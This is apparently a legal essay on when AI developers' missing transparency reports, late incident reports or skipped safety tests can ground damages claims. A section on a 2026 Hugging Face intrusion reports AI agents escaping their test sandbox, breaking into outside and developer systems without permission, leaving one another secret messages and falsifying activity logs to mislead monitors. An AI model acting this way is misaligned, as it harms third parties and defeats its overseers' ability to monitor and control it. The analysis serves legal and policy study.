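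False assurances about safety can also cause large, purely financial losses. Robinson Helicopter bought clutches from Dana Corporation, which changed how it made them but kept certifying that they met the agreed specifications. The new clutches failed more often. Nobody was hurt, but Robinson spent about $1.5 million investigating and replacing them. In *Robinson Helicopter Co. v. Dana Corp.* (2004), the California Supreme Court let Robinson recover this money for fraud. Courts often confine purely financial disputes between businesses to contract law, but this court made an exception because Robinson had relied on Dana's false statements, which exposed it to liability if a helicopter crashed.

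A developer that falsely reports a safety test acts much like Dana. Suppose an insurance company wants a model to process claims and finds two that perform equally well. Developer A charges $1.2 million a year and Developer B $1 million. Developer A promises in its framework that outside experts will test each new model for sabotage, and states in its transparency report that they tested this one. The insurer's purchasing manager writes in a memo that the test is worth the extra $200,000. The model works perfectly for a year, and then a former employee reveals that nobody ran the test.

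In a fraud case, a court would ordinarily compare what the insurer paid with the value of what it received. Developer B's price suggests that an untested model of this quality is worth $1 million, so the loss is $200,000. In a contract case, the court would instead compare what the seller promised with what it delivered. If a tested model of this quality normally costs $1.3 million, the insurer had struck a good bargain and could claim $300,000. To recover the larger sum, the insurer would have to show that the test was part of the contract, which is uncertain if the promise appeared only on Developer A's website.

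A homeowner whose insurance policy turns out to be fake has reason to complain even if the house never burns down, because the premium paid for protection that did not exist. Developer A would argue that the insurer lost nothing because the model never failed, but the insurer could reply that it also paid for something it did not get. To show this, the insurer needs evidence that the test affected the price. If Developer A charged more because its software was easier to use, the missing test may have cost the insurer nothing.

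The claim could also fail if the insurance company cannot prove that it relied on the false statement. The purchasing memo is strong evidence of reliance because the manager wrote it before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. Without it, Developer A could argue that nobody at the company had read the transparency report. And if the manager would have paid $1.2 million even without a test, the false statement did not change the purchase. Because the claim depends on the company's own response to the report, the company can at least describe its decision instead of guessing what a regulator would have done.

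Developer A's promise in its framework to run a test was a statement of intention, so breaking it is fraud only if Developer A never meant to keep it. In its transparency report, however, Developer A falsely described the test as having taken place. If Developer A had run the test six months late and the model had passed, the insurer could claim at most half of the year's premium, or $100,000.

Now suppose that Developer A never claimed to have run the test and published no transparency report. The insurer knew this, or could easily have found out, and paid $1.2 million anyway. It has no false statement to rely on, so it would have to show that Developer A had a duty to tell it about the missing test or concealed that the test was missing. An ordinary breach of the duty to publish therefore leaves a customer with a much weaker claim than a false report does.

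A commercial contract may cap what the developer has to pay, although California law does not let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for its own fraud. Business customers may also be able to sue under the unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money sue over practices that break other laws. The insurer could argue that Developer A's report broke SB 53's ban on false statements, but a court might not allow the claim because SB 53 provides no damages for customers. If the court did allow it, it could order Developer A to return money the insurer had overpaid, but it could not award damages for other losses under this law.

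### Investors who buy at an inflated price

Investors in AI companies face stricter rules when they claim they overpaid. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to investors. An investor who sues must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, that the investor relied on the statement, and that it caused a financial loss.

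In *Dura Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Broudo* (2005), investors accused a drug company of misleading them about its prospects, including whether regulators would approve its spray device for asthma. They argued that they suffered a loss as soon as they bought shares at an inflated price. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because, at the moment of purchase, the buyers owned shares they could have sold for the same inflated price. They needed to show that the price later fell because the truth came out.

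The insurer can claim the overpayment itself because it could not resell its year of access to Developer A's model. A shareholder, by contrast, has to wait for the price to fall and then show why it fell. Suppose Developer A's shares drop from $100 to $85 on the day the news about the missing test appears, while similar companies lose 10 percent because of worries about interest rates. About $10 of the drop is probably unrelated to the test, so a plausible loss is $5 a share. If the shares don't fall, the investor has no damages, even though the false statement may still have been illegal.

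Silence is even harder to sue over. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the use of that fuel in ships. An investor, Moab Partners, complained that the company had not told shareholders about this threat, although a regulation required companies to discuss known trends that could affect their business. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if the company had a duty to disclose. An omission violates that part of the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

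Shareholders of a publicly traded AI developer cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) solely because it never published a transparency report. They may have a claim if the developer announces that its model passed an outside test but leaves out that the model failed another. Congress set a stricter rule for companies that register shares for sale to the public. Buyers of those shares can sue if the registration documents omit facts that securities law required them to contain. Investors in an AI company that goes public could therefore enforce more disclosure in those documents than they could under SB 53.

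The AI statutes may still help shareholders by producing records they can compare with what executives say. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies about this, citing Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a fuller account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let important parts of the case continue, using the regulatory record as evidence that the public statements were false and that the company knew it.

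The same court treated two descriptions of the cars differently. Investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" autonomy, however, has a technical definition, and the court could check whether the cars met it. An AI company that calls its models "responsibly developed" is similarly hard to sue, but a court can test a claim that a model stayed below a capability threshold defined in the company's framework. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, which is prudent for a defendant but would leave investors with less information.

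These suits are still fairly rare. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before. Any damages go to people who lost money on shares. The pedestrian whom the car dragged has a separate claim for her injuries, and it doesn't depend on what Cruise told investors.

### Unanswered requests under European data-protection law

The European Union has gone further than the United States in compensating people for harm that is neither physical nor financial. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the personal data companies hold about them, and Article 82 lets them claim compensation for "non-material" damage, such as distress. If any law allowed damages merely for failing to provide information, the GDPR would be a likely one.

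The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this view in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023). Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. A man it had linked to a party he disliked demanded €1,000 for the upset. The court held that "mere infringement" of the GDPR does not create a right to compensation. The claimant must also prove damage and show that the infringement caused it. But the damage does not have to be serious, so a small amount of real distress can be enough.

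National courts then had to decide what this meant for people whose requests for data went unanswered. In October 2022, a man in Germany asked his former employer whether it was still processing his data. He had to ask repeatedly, and considered the eventual answer incomplete. According to 2B Advice's *BAG on GDPR compensation* (2025), a labor court in Duisburg awarded him €10,000, five times the minimum he had asked for. A higher court overturned the entire award, and the Federal Labor Court upheld that decision in February 2025. Bird & Bird's *Germany* explains that the judges required a well-founded fear that someone would misuse the data, and that bad feelings about the delay were not enough.

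The Court of Justice of the European Union took a somewhat broader view in March 2026. A man in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data 13 days later. The company refused because online reports said he subscribed to newsletters in order to claim compensation. He then demanded at least €1,000. According to its summary of *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court confirmed that refusing access can by itself be the basis of a claim, even if the company did nothing wrong with the data. The damage can consist of uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data.

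That ruling may help people like the former employee, since a person can suffer from not knowing without fearing any particular misuse. But claimants still have to prove that they suffered this uncertainty, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause, as when someone hands over his data only to create a claim. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, add that alleging fear is not enough and that a national court must check whether the fear is well founded.

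Allnutt and Becker also discuss a 2025 case in which a bank employee sent a job applicant's details to the wrong person. The Court of Justice held that the bank's degree of fault could not affect the amount of compensation, because compensation under Article 82 is meant to make up for damage, not to punish. A company that deliberately ignores a request therefore owes no more than one that forgot it, if the harm to the person is the same.

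European law thus recognizes a kind of informational injury, but the claimant has to prove that the injury was real. The injury also concerns information about the claimant. A person can plausibly say that he lost sleep wondering what his former employer knew about him. Millions of people could say that a missing transparency report made them uneasy about a model, and it would be hard to tell whose unease was actually related to the report.

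### California's chatbot laws

California has been more willing to create private claims for people harmed by chatbots. Its *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish details of that protocol.

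Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Suppose a man spends $30 on virtual gifts for what he believes is a woman and later learns that it is a chatbot. If the operator was required to tell him, and he would not have bought the gifts had he known, he could recover $1,000 for his $30 loss. The fixed amount makes a small loss worth suing over, but the plaintiff must still have lost something because of the violation.

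"Injury in fact" is also the phrase federal courts use for standing, so a user might cite *Akins* and argue that the missing notice was an injury even without the $30. The notice is information the legislature wanted users to have, unlike the contact address in *Boorstein*. But *Price* weighs against this argument, since the information missing from the wage statement was also meant for the employee. A user who never looked for the operator's published suicide protocol would have an even weaker case.

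In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, a stricter law for children. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, reduce the risks they find and publish a child safety policy. They will later need independent audits. They must also protect children with measures such as a crisis protocol, limits on daily use and reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

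Only violations of the specific protections can lead to private claims. Under section 21816 of the law, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child who suffers "actual harm" can sue if an operator violates one of five listed groups of duties. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The duties to publish the policy, assess the risks and hire an auditor are not on the list, though public prosecutors can seek penalties for violations of any part of the law. The law also blocks private suits under the unfair competition law, which SB 53 does not expressly do.

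The list nevertheless includes some duties to provide information. Operators must regularly remind children that they are talking to an AI. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Unlike a policy posted on a website, these messages go to someone who can act immediately. It is clear who should have received a missing message, but a child would still have to show that its absence led to the harm.

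The private claim narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. Successive summaries on the CalMatters site (2026) show that amendments removed punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to children. Even so, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the private claim as an exception among the year's AI and privacy bills, which otherwise left enforcement to the state.

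Suppose an operator deliberately publishes no child safety policy and never sets up a crisis protocol, and a 15-year-old seriously injures herself after its chatbot encourages her to. She can sue over the missing protocol and recover her actual damages if she proves a protocol would have prevented the injury. A prosecutor can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for the missing policy, but that money goes to the government.

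## Would anyone have acted on the information in time?

Adam's Law gives the injured 15-year-old no claim over the missing child safety policy. If it did, she would still have to show that somebody, perhaps a parent, would have looked for the policy, seen that the operator had no crisis protocol, and taken the chatbot away before she hurt herself. People who believe that failing to publish injures no one assume that claimants can rarely show that anyone would have acted on the information. Gita Landeros's lawyers had a good chance of showing this, because the authorities took her into custody as soon as a doctor reported her injuries.

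Information prevents an injury in four steps: the developer publishes or reports it, someone reads it, the reader acts on it, and the action prevents the injury in time. A court assumes the first step because it asks what would have happened if the developer had done its duty. The claimant has to prove the other three.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a developer fails to publish a transparency report that would have revealed a dangerous flaw, and the flaw injures a user. Suppose also that if the report had been published, there was a 30 percent chance that someone able to help would have read it, a 40 percent chance that this reader would have acted, and a 50 percent chance that the action would have prevented the injury. The chance that publication would have prevented the injury is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 percent, while the user must show a chance of more than 50 percent to prove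 causation.

For three equally likely steps to have a 50 percent chance of all happening, each must be about 79 percent likely, because 0.794 × 0.794 × 0.794 is just over 0.5. Jurors who think each step was 60 percent likely may mistakenly feel that the claimant has proved all three, but the chance that all three would have happened is only about 22 percent.

Good evidence about some of the steps may not be enough. If the user finds a safety researcher who would certainly have read the report and warned the developer's customers, the first two figures rise to 100 percent. But the third is still 50 percent, and a claimant who proves exactly 50 percent loses. The electricity company that refuses any model that has failed a shutdown test is in a much stronger position, because a 95 percent chance at each step gives a combined chance of 86 percent.

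A public document can also have many readers. If each of 12 readers had an independent 6 percent chance of preventing the injury, the chance that at least one would have prevented it would be about 52 percent. But readers seldom act independently. Journalists follow one another's stories, and a developer that would have ignored one warning would probably have ignored the others. A confidential report to a state agency has few readers.

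If the flaw injures 1,000 people, the same 6 percent means that publication would on average have prevented 60 injuries, although none of the 1,000 can prove a case from that figure alone. Their proof depends partly on who would have made the decision. If each customer would have decided whether to stop using the model, about 60 would have escaped injury. If one regulator would have decided for everybody, there was a 6 percent chance that all 1,000 would have escaped, and otherwise none would. The average is the same, but in the second case every claimant could prove causation with the same internal memo from the regulator.

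### Whether people read disclosures and respond to them

Most people do not read documents that companies publish for their benefit. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. The license was easy to open, so the paper attributes the low readership to the effort of reading and understanding it.

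In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used records of software shoppers' clicks and found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy the product whether the terms were fair or one-sided. A claimant who proves that he or she would have opened a transparency report therefore still hasn't proved that he or she would have acted on it.

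Software licenses are an imperfect comparison because they contain mostly legal terms that a shopper may reasonably expect never to need, whereas a hospital choosing a model has staff whose job includes reading about its risks. Even if most people wouldn't have read the report, one reader is enough if that reader would have protected the claimant.

Disclosure can have a measurable effect on safety even when it contains nothing new. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, public companies that own American mines have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. They must also file a special notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which signifies a particularly serious safety violation. This information was all already on the federal mine safety agency's website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could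 therefore measure the effect of putting the same facts where investors would see them.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a comparison of mines whose owners had to report safety information to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. Where reporting was required, safety citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. The reports seem to have worked through investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the mine safety agency's website. The share price also typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more.

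*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, however, found that the stock market did not respond to coal companies' mandatory periodic safety disclosures, and usually did not respond to an accident that killed one miner. This casts some doubt on Christensen and colleagues' explanation for the fall in injuries. It does not contradict the fall itself, since managers may have made their mines safer because they feared a reaction from investors that would not have come.

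A miner hurt at a company that illegally left out its safety record could not win with the 13 percent figure alone, because it is far below one half. The miner would need evidence specific to the company, such as a plan to repair a tunnel roof before the next quarterly report.

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and by January 1998 the county was issuing restaurants window cards showing the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterward restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than those with a B. Jin and Leslie also found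 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent, and that diners moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the drop.

Restaurant hygiene grading was close to ideal for a disclosure law, because the information was a single letter that customers saw while choosing where to eat. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the policy debates it identified.

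But Ho and colleagues found that the fall in illness had another cause. A few years before the grades appeared, Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 percent in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, and by 20 percent in Los Angeles County. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, it showed the same "effect" in counties that had not changed their grading policies. They found no effect of grading once they used better comparisons.

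Jin and Leslie replied that the Los Angeles grades might have made restaurants cleaner in neighboring counties too. They also accepted part of the criticism of their statistical method. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling since 1994. Their best argument is that the supposed benefit appeared at full strength throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998, when most of the county's restaurants cannot have had a grade. The county had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year.

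Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and revenue. If those findings are correct, customers read the grades and acted on them, and restaurants responded, but there is no good evidence that fewer people became ill. A claimant with food poisoning could therefore prove that grades influence customers and restaurants, but still lose because they could not prove that grades prevent illness.

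Legislators are now making similar assumptions about AI. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three gaps in laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. The required information may not be enough for the law's purpose, its accuracy may go unchecked, and even true and useful information may not change what developers do.

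Shen and colleagues argue that the last of these goes well only if readers understand the information, have an alternative, and respond in a way that pushes the company in the right direction. A customer who learns that a model has a worrying flaw may keep using it if every other model good enough for the job has the same flaw. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from reporting too much than from reporting too little.

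Shen and colleagues also point out that a private plaintiff under AB 2013 would have to prove harm from the failure to disclose. An author whose book a developer used without permission may have been harmed by that use, but would still have to show harm from the developer's failure to disclose it. They recommend that governments design disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else. That would make it more likely that somebody reads a transparency report, but a claimant would have to predict one more person's response.

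### What late notice of a data breach costs

In lawsuits over stolen data, courts have had to separate the harm caused by the theft from the harm caused by late notice of it. California requires a business to tell customers about a data breach "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" (quoted in *Sony Network Data Breach Class Action Suffers Setback* on Eric Goldman's blog). Customers injured by a violation can sue, a right that SB 53 does not give to the public. They still often lose because they cannot identify what harm the delay caused them.

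Hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network on April 16 or 17, 2011. According to the complaint described in *In re Sony Gaming Networks and Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (S.D. Cal. 2014), Sony knew by April 17 that the hackers had taken customers' data but did not tell the public until April 26. In the meantime, it took the network offline and announced only that certain functions were down. The customers wanted compensation for credit monitoring, the weeks they could not use the network, and the reduced value of their consoles.

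According to *Sony data breach case stripped down but not gone* (2014), the court rejected the negligence claims based on the delay because the customers had not connected any of these losses to the delay. The network would have been offline even if Sony had emailed everyone on April 17. One customer paid about $10 a month for credit monitoring, but an earlier notice would have given him the same reason to buy it, and he did not say when he bought it. Another found two unauthorized charges on his card in October 2011, more than five months after Sony's announcement, so he had had plenty of time to replace the card.

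A longer delay makes such a claim more plausible. Paul Dugas was a regular customer of a Sheraton hotel spa in San Diego. He alleged that Starwood, the hotel's franchisor, discovered a breach in April 2015 but did not announce it until that November, and that a stranger used his credit card in the meantime. A prompt notice could have helped him during those months. But in *Dugas v. Starwood Hotels & Resorts Worldwide, Inc.* (2016), the same federal court noted that he did not claim to have paid for any of the stranger's purchases himself, and found that his vague references to financial losses did not establish an injury.

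Dugas had more success alleging that the hotel had not used reasonable security measures. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Denies Franchisors Motion to Dismiss Claims* reports that the court let this claim proceed. Better security might have prevented the theft itself, so he did not need to say what he would have done with earlier notice.

The same court stated the rule for late notices directly in a later ruling, reproduced by the law firm Severson. The plaintiff, Razuki, had to show that the delay "led to incremental harm", meaning harm beyond what the breach would have caused if the company had given notice on time. He could not, and he had not shown that the delay was unreasonable either.

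Suppose a thief steals a customer's card details on day 0. The company is legally required to notify her by day 30 but doesn't do so until day 90. The thief spends $200 on day 10, $500 on day 60 and $800 on day 120, and her bank refunds nothing.

If she can cancel the card as soon as she hears about the theft, only the $500 counts, because the purchase on day 10 happened before the notice was due and she could have prevented the one on day 120 after receiving the late notice. She must also show that she would probably have canceled the card if the notice had come on day 30. If there is a 60 percent chance that she would have, she can recover the full $500, but if the chance is 40 percent, she recovers nothing.

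The answer changes if protection takes time. Suppose the stolen information is harder to replace than a card number, and the replacement takes 60 days. Timely notice would have protected her from day 90 onward. She would still have lost the $500 on day 60, but the delay cost her the $800 on day 120, because the late notice could not protect her until day 150. A claimant therefore needs to know how long the remedy would have taken as well as how late the notice was. The same applies to an AI developer's customers, who may need weeks to replace a faulty model.

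### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is the best available test of whether a report to the state would have prevented anything. Some of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August, which Axios summarizes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | AI agents hijack a German website, in an incident that Reuters later links to OpenAI |
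| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; staff let the test continue |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an attack by an AI agent |
| July 19 | OpenAI's agents break into parts of OpenAI's own systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that the law did not require a report |

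The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A report filed after OpenAI made that connection could not have prevented the attack or helped anyone stop it, because Hugging Face had already done so.

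Such a report might have saved Hugging Face a little money afterward. Suppose Hugging Face was paying investigators $50,000 a day to find out who was responsible, and OpenAI knew the answer for three days before announcing it. The delay would have cost Hugging Face up to $150,000. The customers in the data-breach cases could not identify this kind of incremental harm. But SB 53 requires developers to report to the state and does not mention telling the victim, so Hugging Face would need another legal basis for a duty to inform it.

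A claim that OpenAI should have reported the warning signs earlier is more promising. If OpenAI had been required to report what its monitoring tool found on June 27, SB 53's 15-day limit would have expired on July 12. That was only four days before Hugging Face's announcement, and the attack may already have been under way by then. A report on what the OpenAI team saw in late May would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the announcement.

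Someone at the Office of Emergency Services would have read a report, because the act requires the office to review developers' incident reports. It is much less certain that anyone would have acted on it. Under the reporting provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but the provision does not list companies that the model might attack. In May, nobody seems to have known that Hugging Face would be a target. An official would have had to persuade OpenAI to stop its tests using a report that could have been only a few sentences long.

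OpenAI's staff had far more information than the state would have received and could have ended the test, but on June 27 they decided that they did not need to. Axios reports that the company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A defendant could argue that officials with less information and expertise would probably not have been more alarmed. Hugging Face could reply that having to write to the government might have brought the matter to senior managers, who might have judged it differently from the employees on call. That is possible, but Hugging Face would need evidence of how OpenAI handled such reports.

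Publicity had more visible effects. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI paused a form of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the hijacking of the German website had become public in May, some of this might have happened before July, and Hugging Face might have escaped harm.

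This is the best argument that silence contributed to the attack, but it has two weaknesses. The attack that companies reacted to in July targeted a well-known business and involved some 700 agents, and one hijacked website would probably have worried them less. SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential, so even if OpenAI had reported the German incident to the state, the public would not have learned about it from that report.

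### Whether the law required a report

A claimant cannot complain about a missing report unless the law required one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

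Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the research institute LawAI, were less certain that the attack fell outside the law. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. The three categories that require actual harm did not apply. That left the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer and has conditions about tests and catastrophic risk.

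According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers in a test, or they may simply have used every means they could find. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, but it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. KQED instead reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the act excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

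They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and this attack was a small example.

The evidence of deception became stronger after they wrote. In late August, according to Mission Local, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report describing agents that left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log fairly clearly deceives whoever monitors it. Snow spoke more than two weeks before the report was published, so his statement is weaker evidence about the law than it first appears, although the question of catastrophic risk remains difficult.

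The uncertainty would hurt a claimant. A court that agreed with Snow would find no breach, and one that disagreed would still have to consider what the state would have done with a report. State officials concluded that even a completed attack did not meet the threshold, so it would be hard to argue that the same office would have intervened urgently over the milder signs in May.

Arnold and Llerena object that the threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the public is in more danger, without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would require reports of unexpected events and security failures before harm occurs, and let governments warn companies that may be vulnerable. "Information is only as valuable as the actions it informs," they write. If California adopted both changes, a company in Hugging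 Face's position could at least argue that it would have been warned directly.

OpenAI's narrower proposal would make SB 53 cover what models do during training and testing, including conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web reports that developers would also have to monitor these models for serious incidents. The proposal would make an attack like the one on Hugging Face much easier to classify. The monitoring requirement might help victims more than the reporting requirement, since the developer can switch off its own model as soon as it notices a problem.

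### What the deadlines can prevent

Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if the danger is imminent. These deadlines determine which injuries an on-time report could have prevented. The table assumes that a developer discovers an incident at noon on June 1, that the same danger later injures someone, and that a developer reporting on time would have done so right at the deadline.

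| Injury | 24-hour limit | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours after discovery | Too soon | Too soon | Too soon |
| 2 days after discovery | 1 day to act | Too soon | Too soon |
| 10 days after discovery | 9 days to act | 7 days to act | Too soon |
| 20 days after discovery | 19 days to act | 17 days to act | 5 days to act |

Someone injured on the tenth day could therefore have a claim in New York but not under California's ordinary limit. A California claimant might argue that a careful developer would have reported sooner than the law required, but that argument would rest on reasonable care, and the missed deadline would not strengthen it.

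The claimant has to check that the time left for acting was long enough for the particular remedy, as with the customer who waits 60 days for protection. Five days may be enough to persuade a developer to withdraw a model, but may not be enough for an electricity company to remove that model from its control systems.

Each reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the parties may disagree about when that was. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's employees saw suspicious behavior in May, its monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and it publicly connected its models to the attack on July 21. If OpenAI discovered the incident only after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, its own announcement came well within 15 days, though a public announcement is not a report to the state. If OpenAI discovered the incident on June 27, a 72-hour limit would have required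 a report by June 30, more than two weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. The outside investigators cannot settle the question, because they agreed not to examine how the company responded to what it knew.

Even the shortest reporting deadline may be too long once an attack has begun. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. An authority that learns of such an attack a day later can help contain the damage or protect the next target, but the first victim will usually have to depend on its own defenses or the developer's.

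## When a skipped evaluation or safeguard can support damages

Someone hurt after a developer left out a safeguard promised in its framework has a much stronger claim than someone who complains about a late report, because the safeguard did not depend on an outside reader taking action. The claim can still fail if the safeguard would have been too weak to prevent the harm. A skipped evaluation is a weaker basis for damages, because running it would have prevented the harm only if the developer had also acted on the result.

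### From a skipped test to an injury

Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test each new model's ability to break into computer networks. If a model does too well, then before release the developer must add a filter that blocks requests for help with such attacks. The developer skips the test, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, which injures a patient. To connect the injury to the skipped test, the patient has to show that the test would have detected the danger, that the framework would then have required the filter, and that the filter would have stopped the attack.

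If the evidence puts these chances at 80, 95 and 75 percent, multiplying them gives 57 percent, so the patient proves causation. If the test had only a 60 percent chance of detecting the danger, instead of 80, the result is 43 percent and the patient loses, although the developer behaved just as badly. With the other two figures fixed, detection has to be a little over 70 percent likely for the claim to succeed.

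The middle figure is high because the court assumes that the developer would have done its duty, which included adding the filter after a bad result. A court is unlikely to let a developer excuse one broken promise by arguing that it would have broken another and ignored the result. The remaining 5 percent covers the chance that the result would have fallen just short of the framework's threshold. Under a looser framework, managers might only have to "consider" the results. If that made the filter 50 percent likely, the total would fall to 30 percent even with the better test.

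The table compares different breaches that might precede the same attack.

| What the developer did | What the patient must show | Chance that compliance would have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, found the danger, left out the filter | The filter would have stopped the attack | 75% |
| Skipped a test with an 80% chance of detecting the danger | Detection, required response, effective filter | 57% |
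| Skipped a test with a 60% chance of detecting the danger | Detection, required response, effective filter | 43% |
| Ran the test, added the filter, did not publish the result | An outside reader would have prevented the attack | Close to zero without such a reader |

In the last case the developer had already done everything the test result called for, and the criminal got past the filter anyway.

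When a developer skips a test, there is no result to show the jury, so experts have to reconstruct one unless the court relieves the plaintiff of the burden of proof. The simplest way is to run the promised test on the same model afterward, if the developer has kept a copy. The experts should use methods available when the model was released, because a better test developed later might detect a danger that the promised one would have missed.

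### Whether the safeguard would have been enough

Even if a developer knows how often its filter blocks a dangerous request, the patient still needs to know whether it would have stopped this criminal. Suppose the filter has a 75 percent chance of blocking any one request, and the criminal needed only one to get through. If the attempts were independent, the filter would have had a 56 percent chance of blocking two attempts and a 42 percent chance of blocking three.

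A filter that catches one version of a request will often catch the next, so real attempts are not independent. The developer might also have closed the account after the first blocked request. The criminal's chat logs would help here because they record how much effort the attack took without a filter and how readily the criminal changed approach when one failed.

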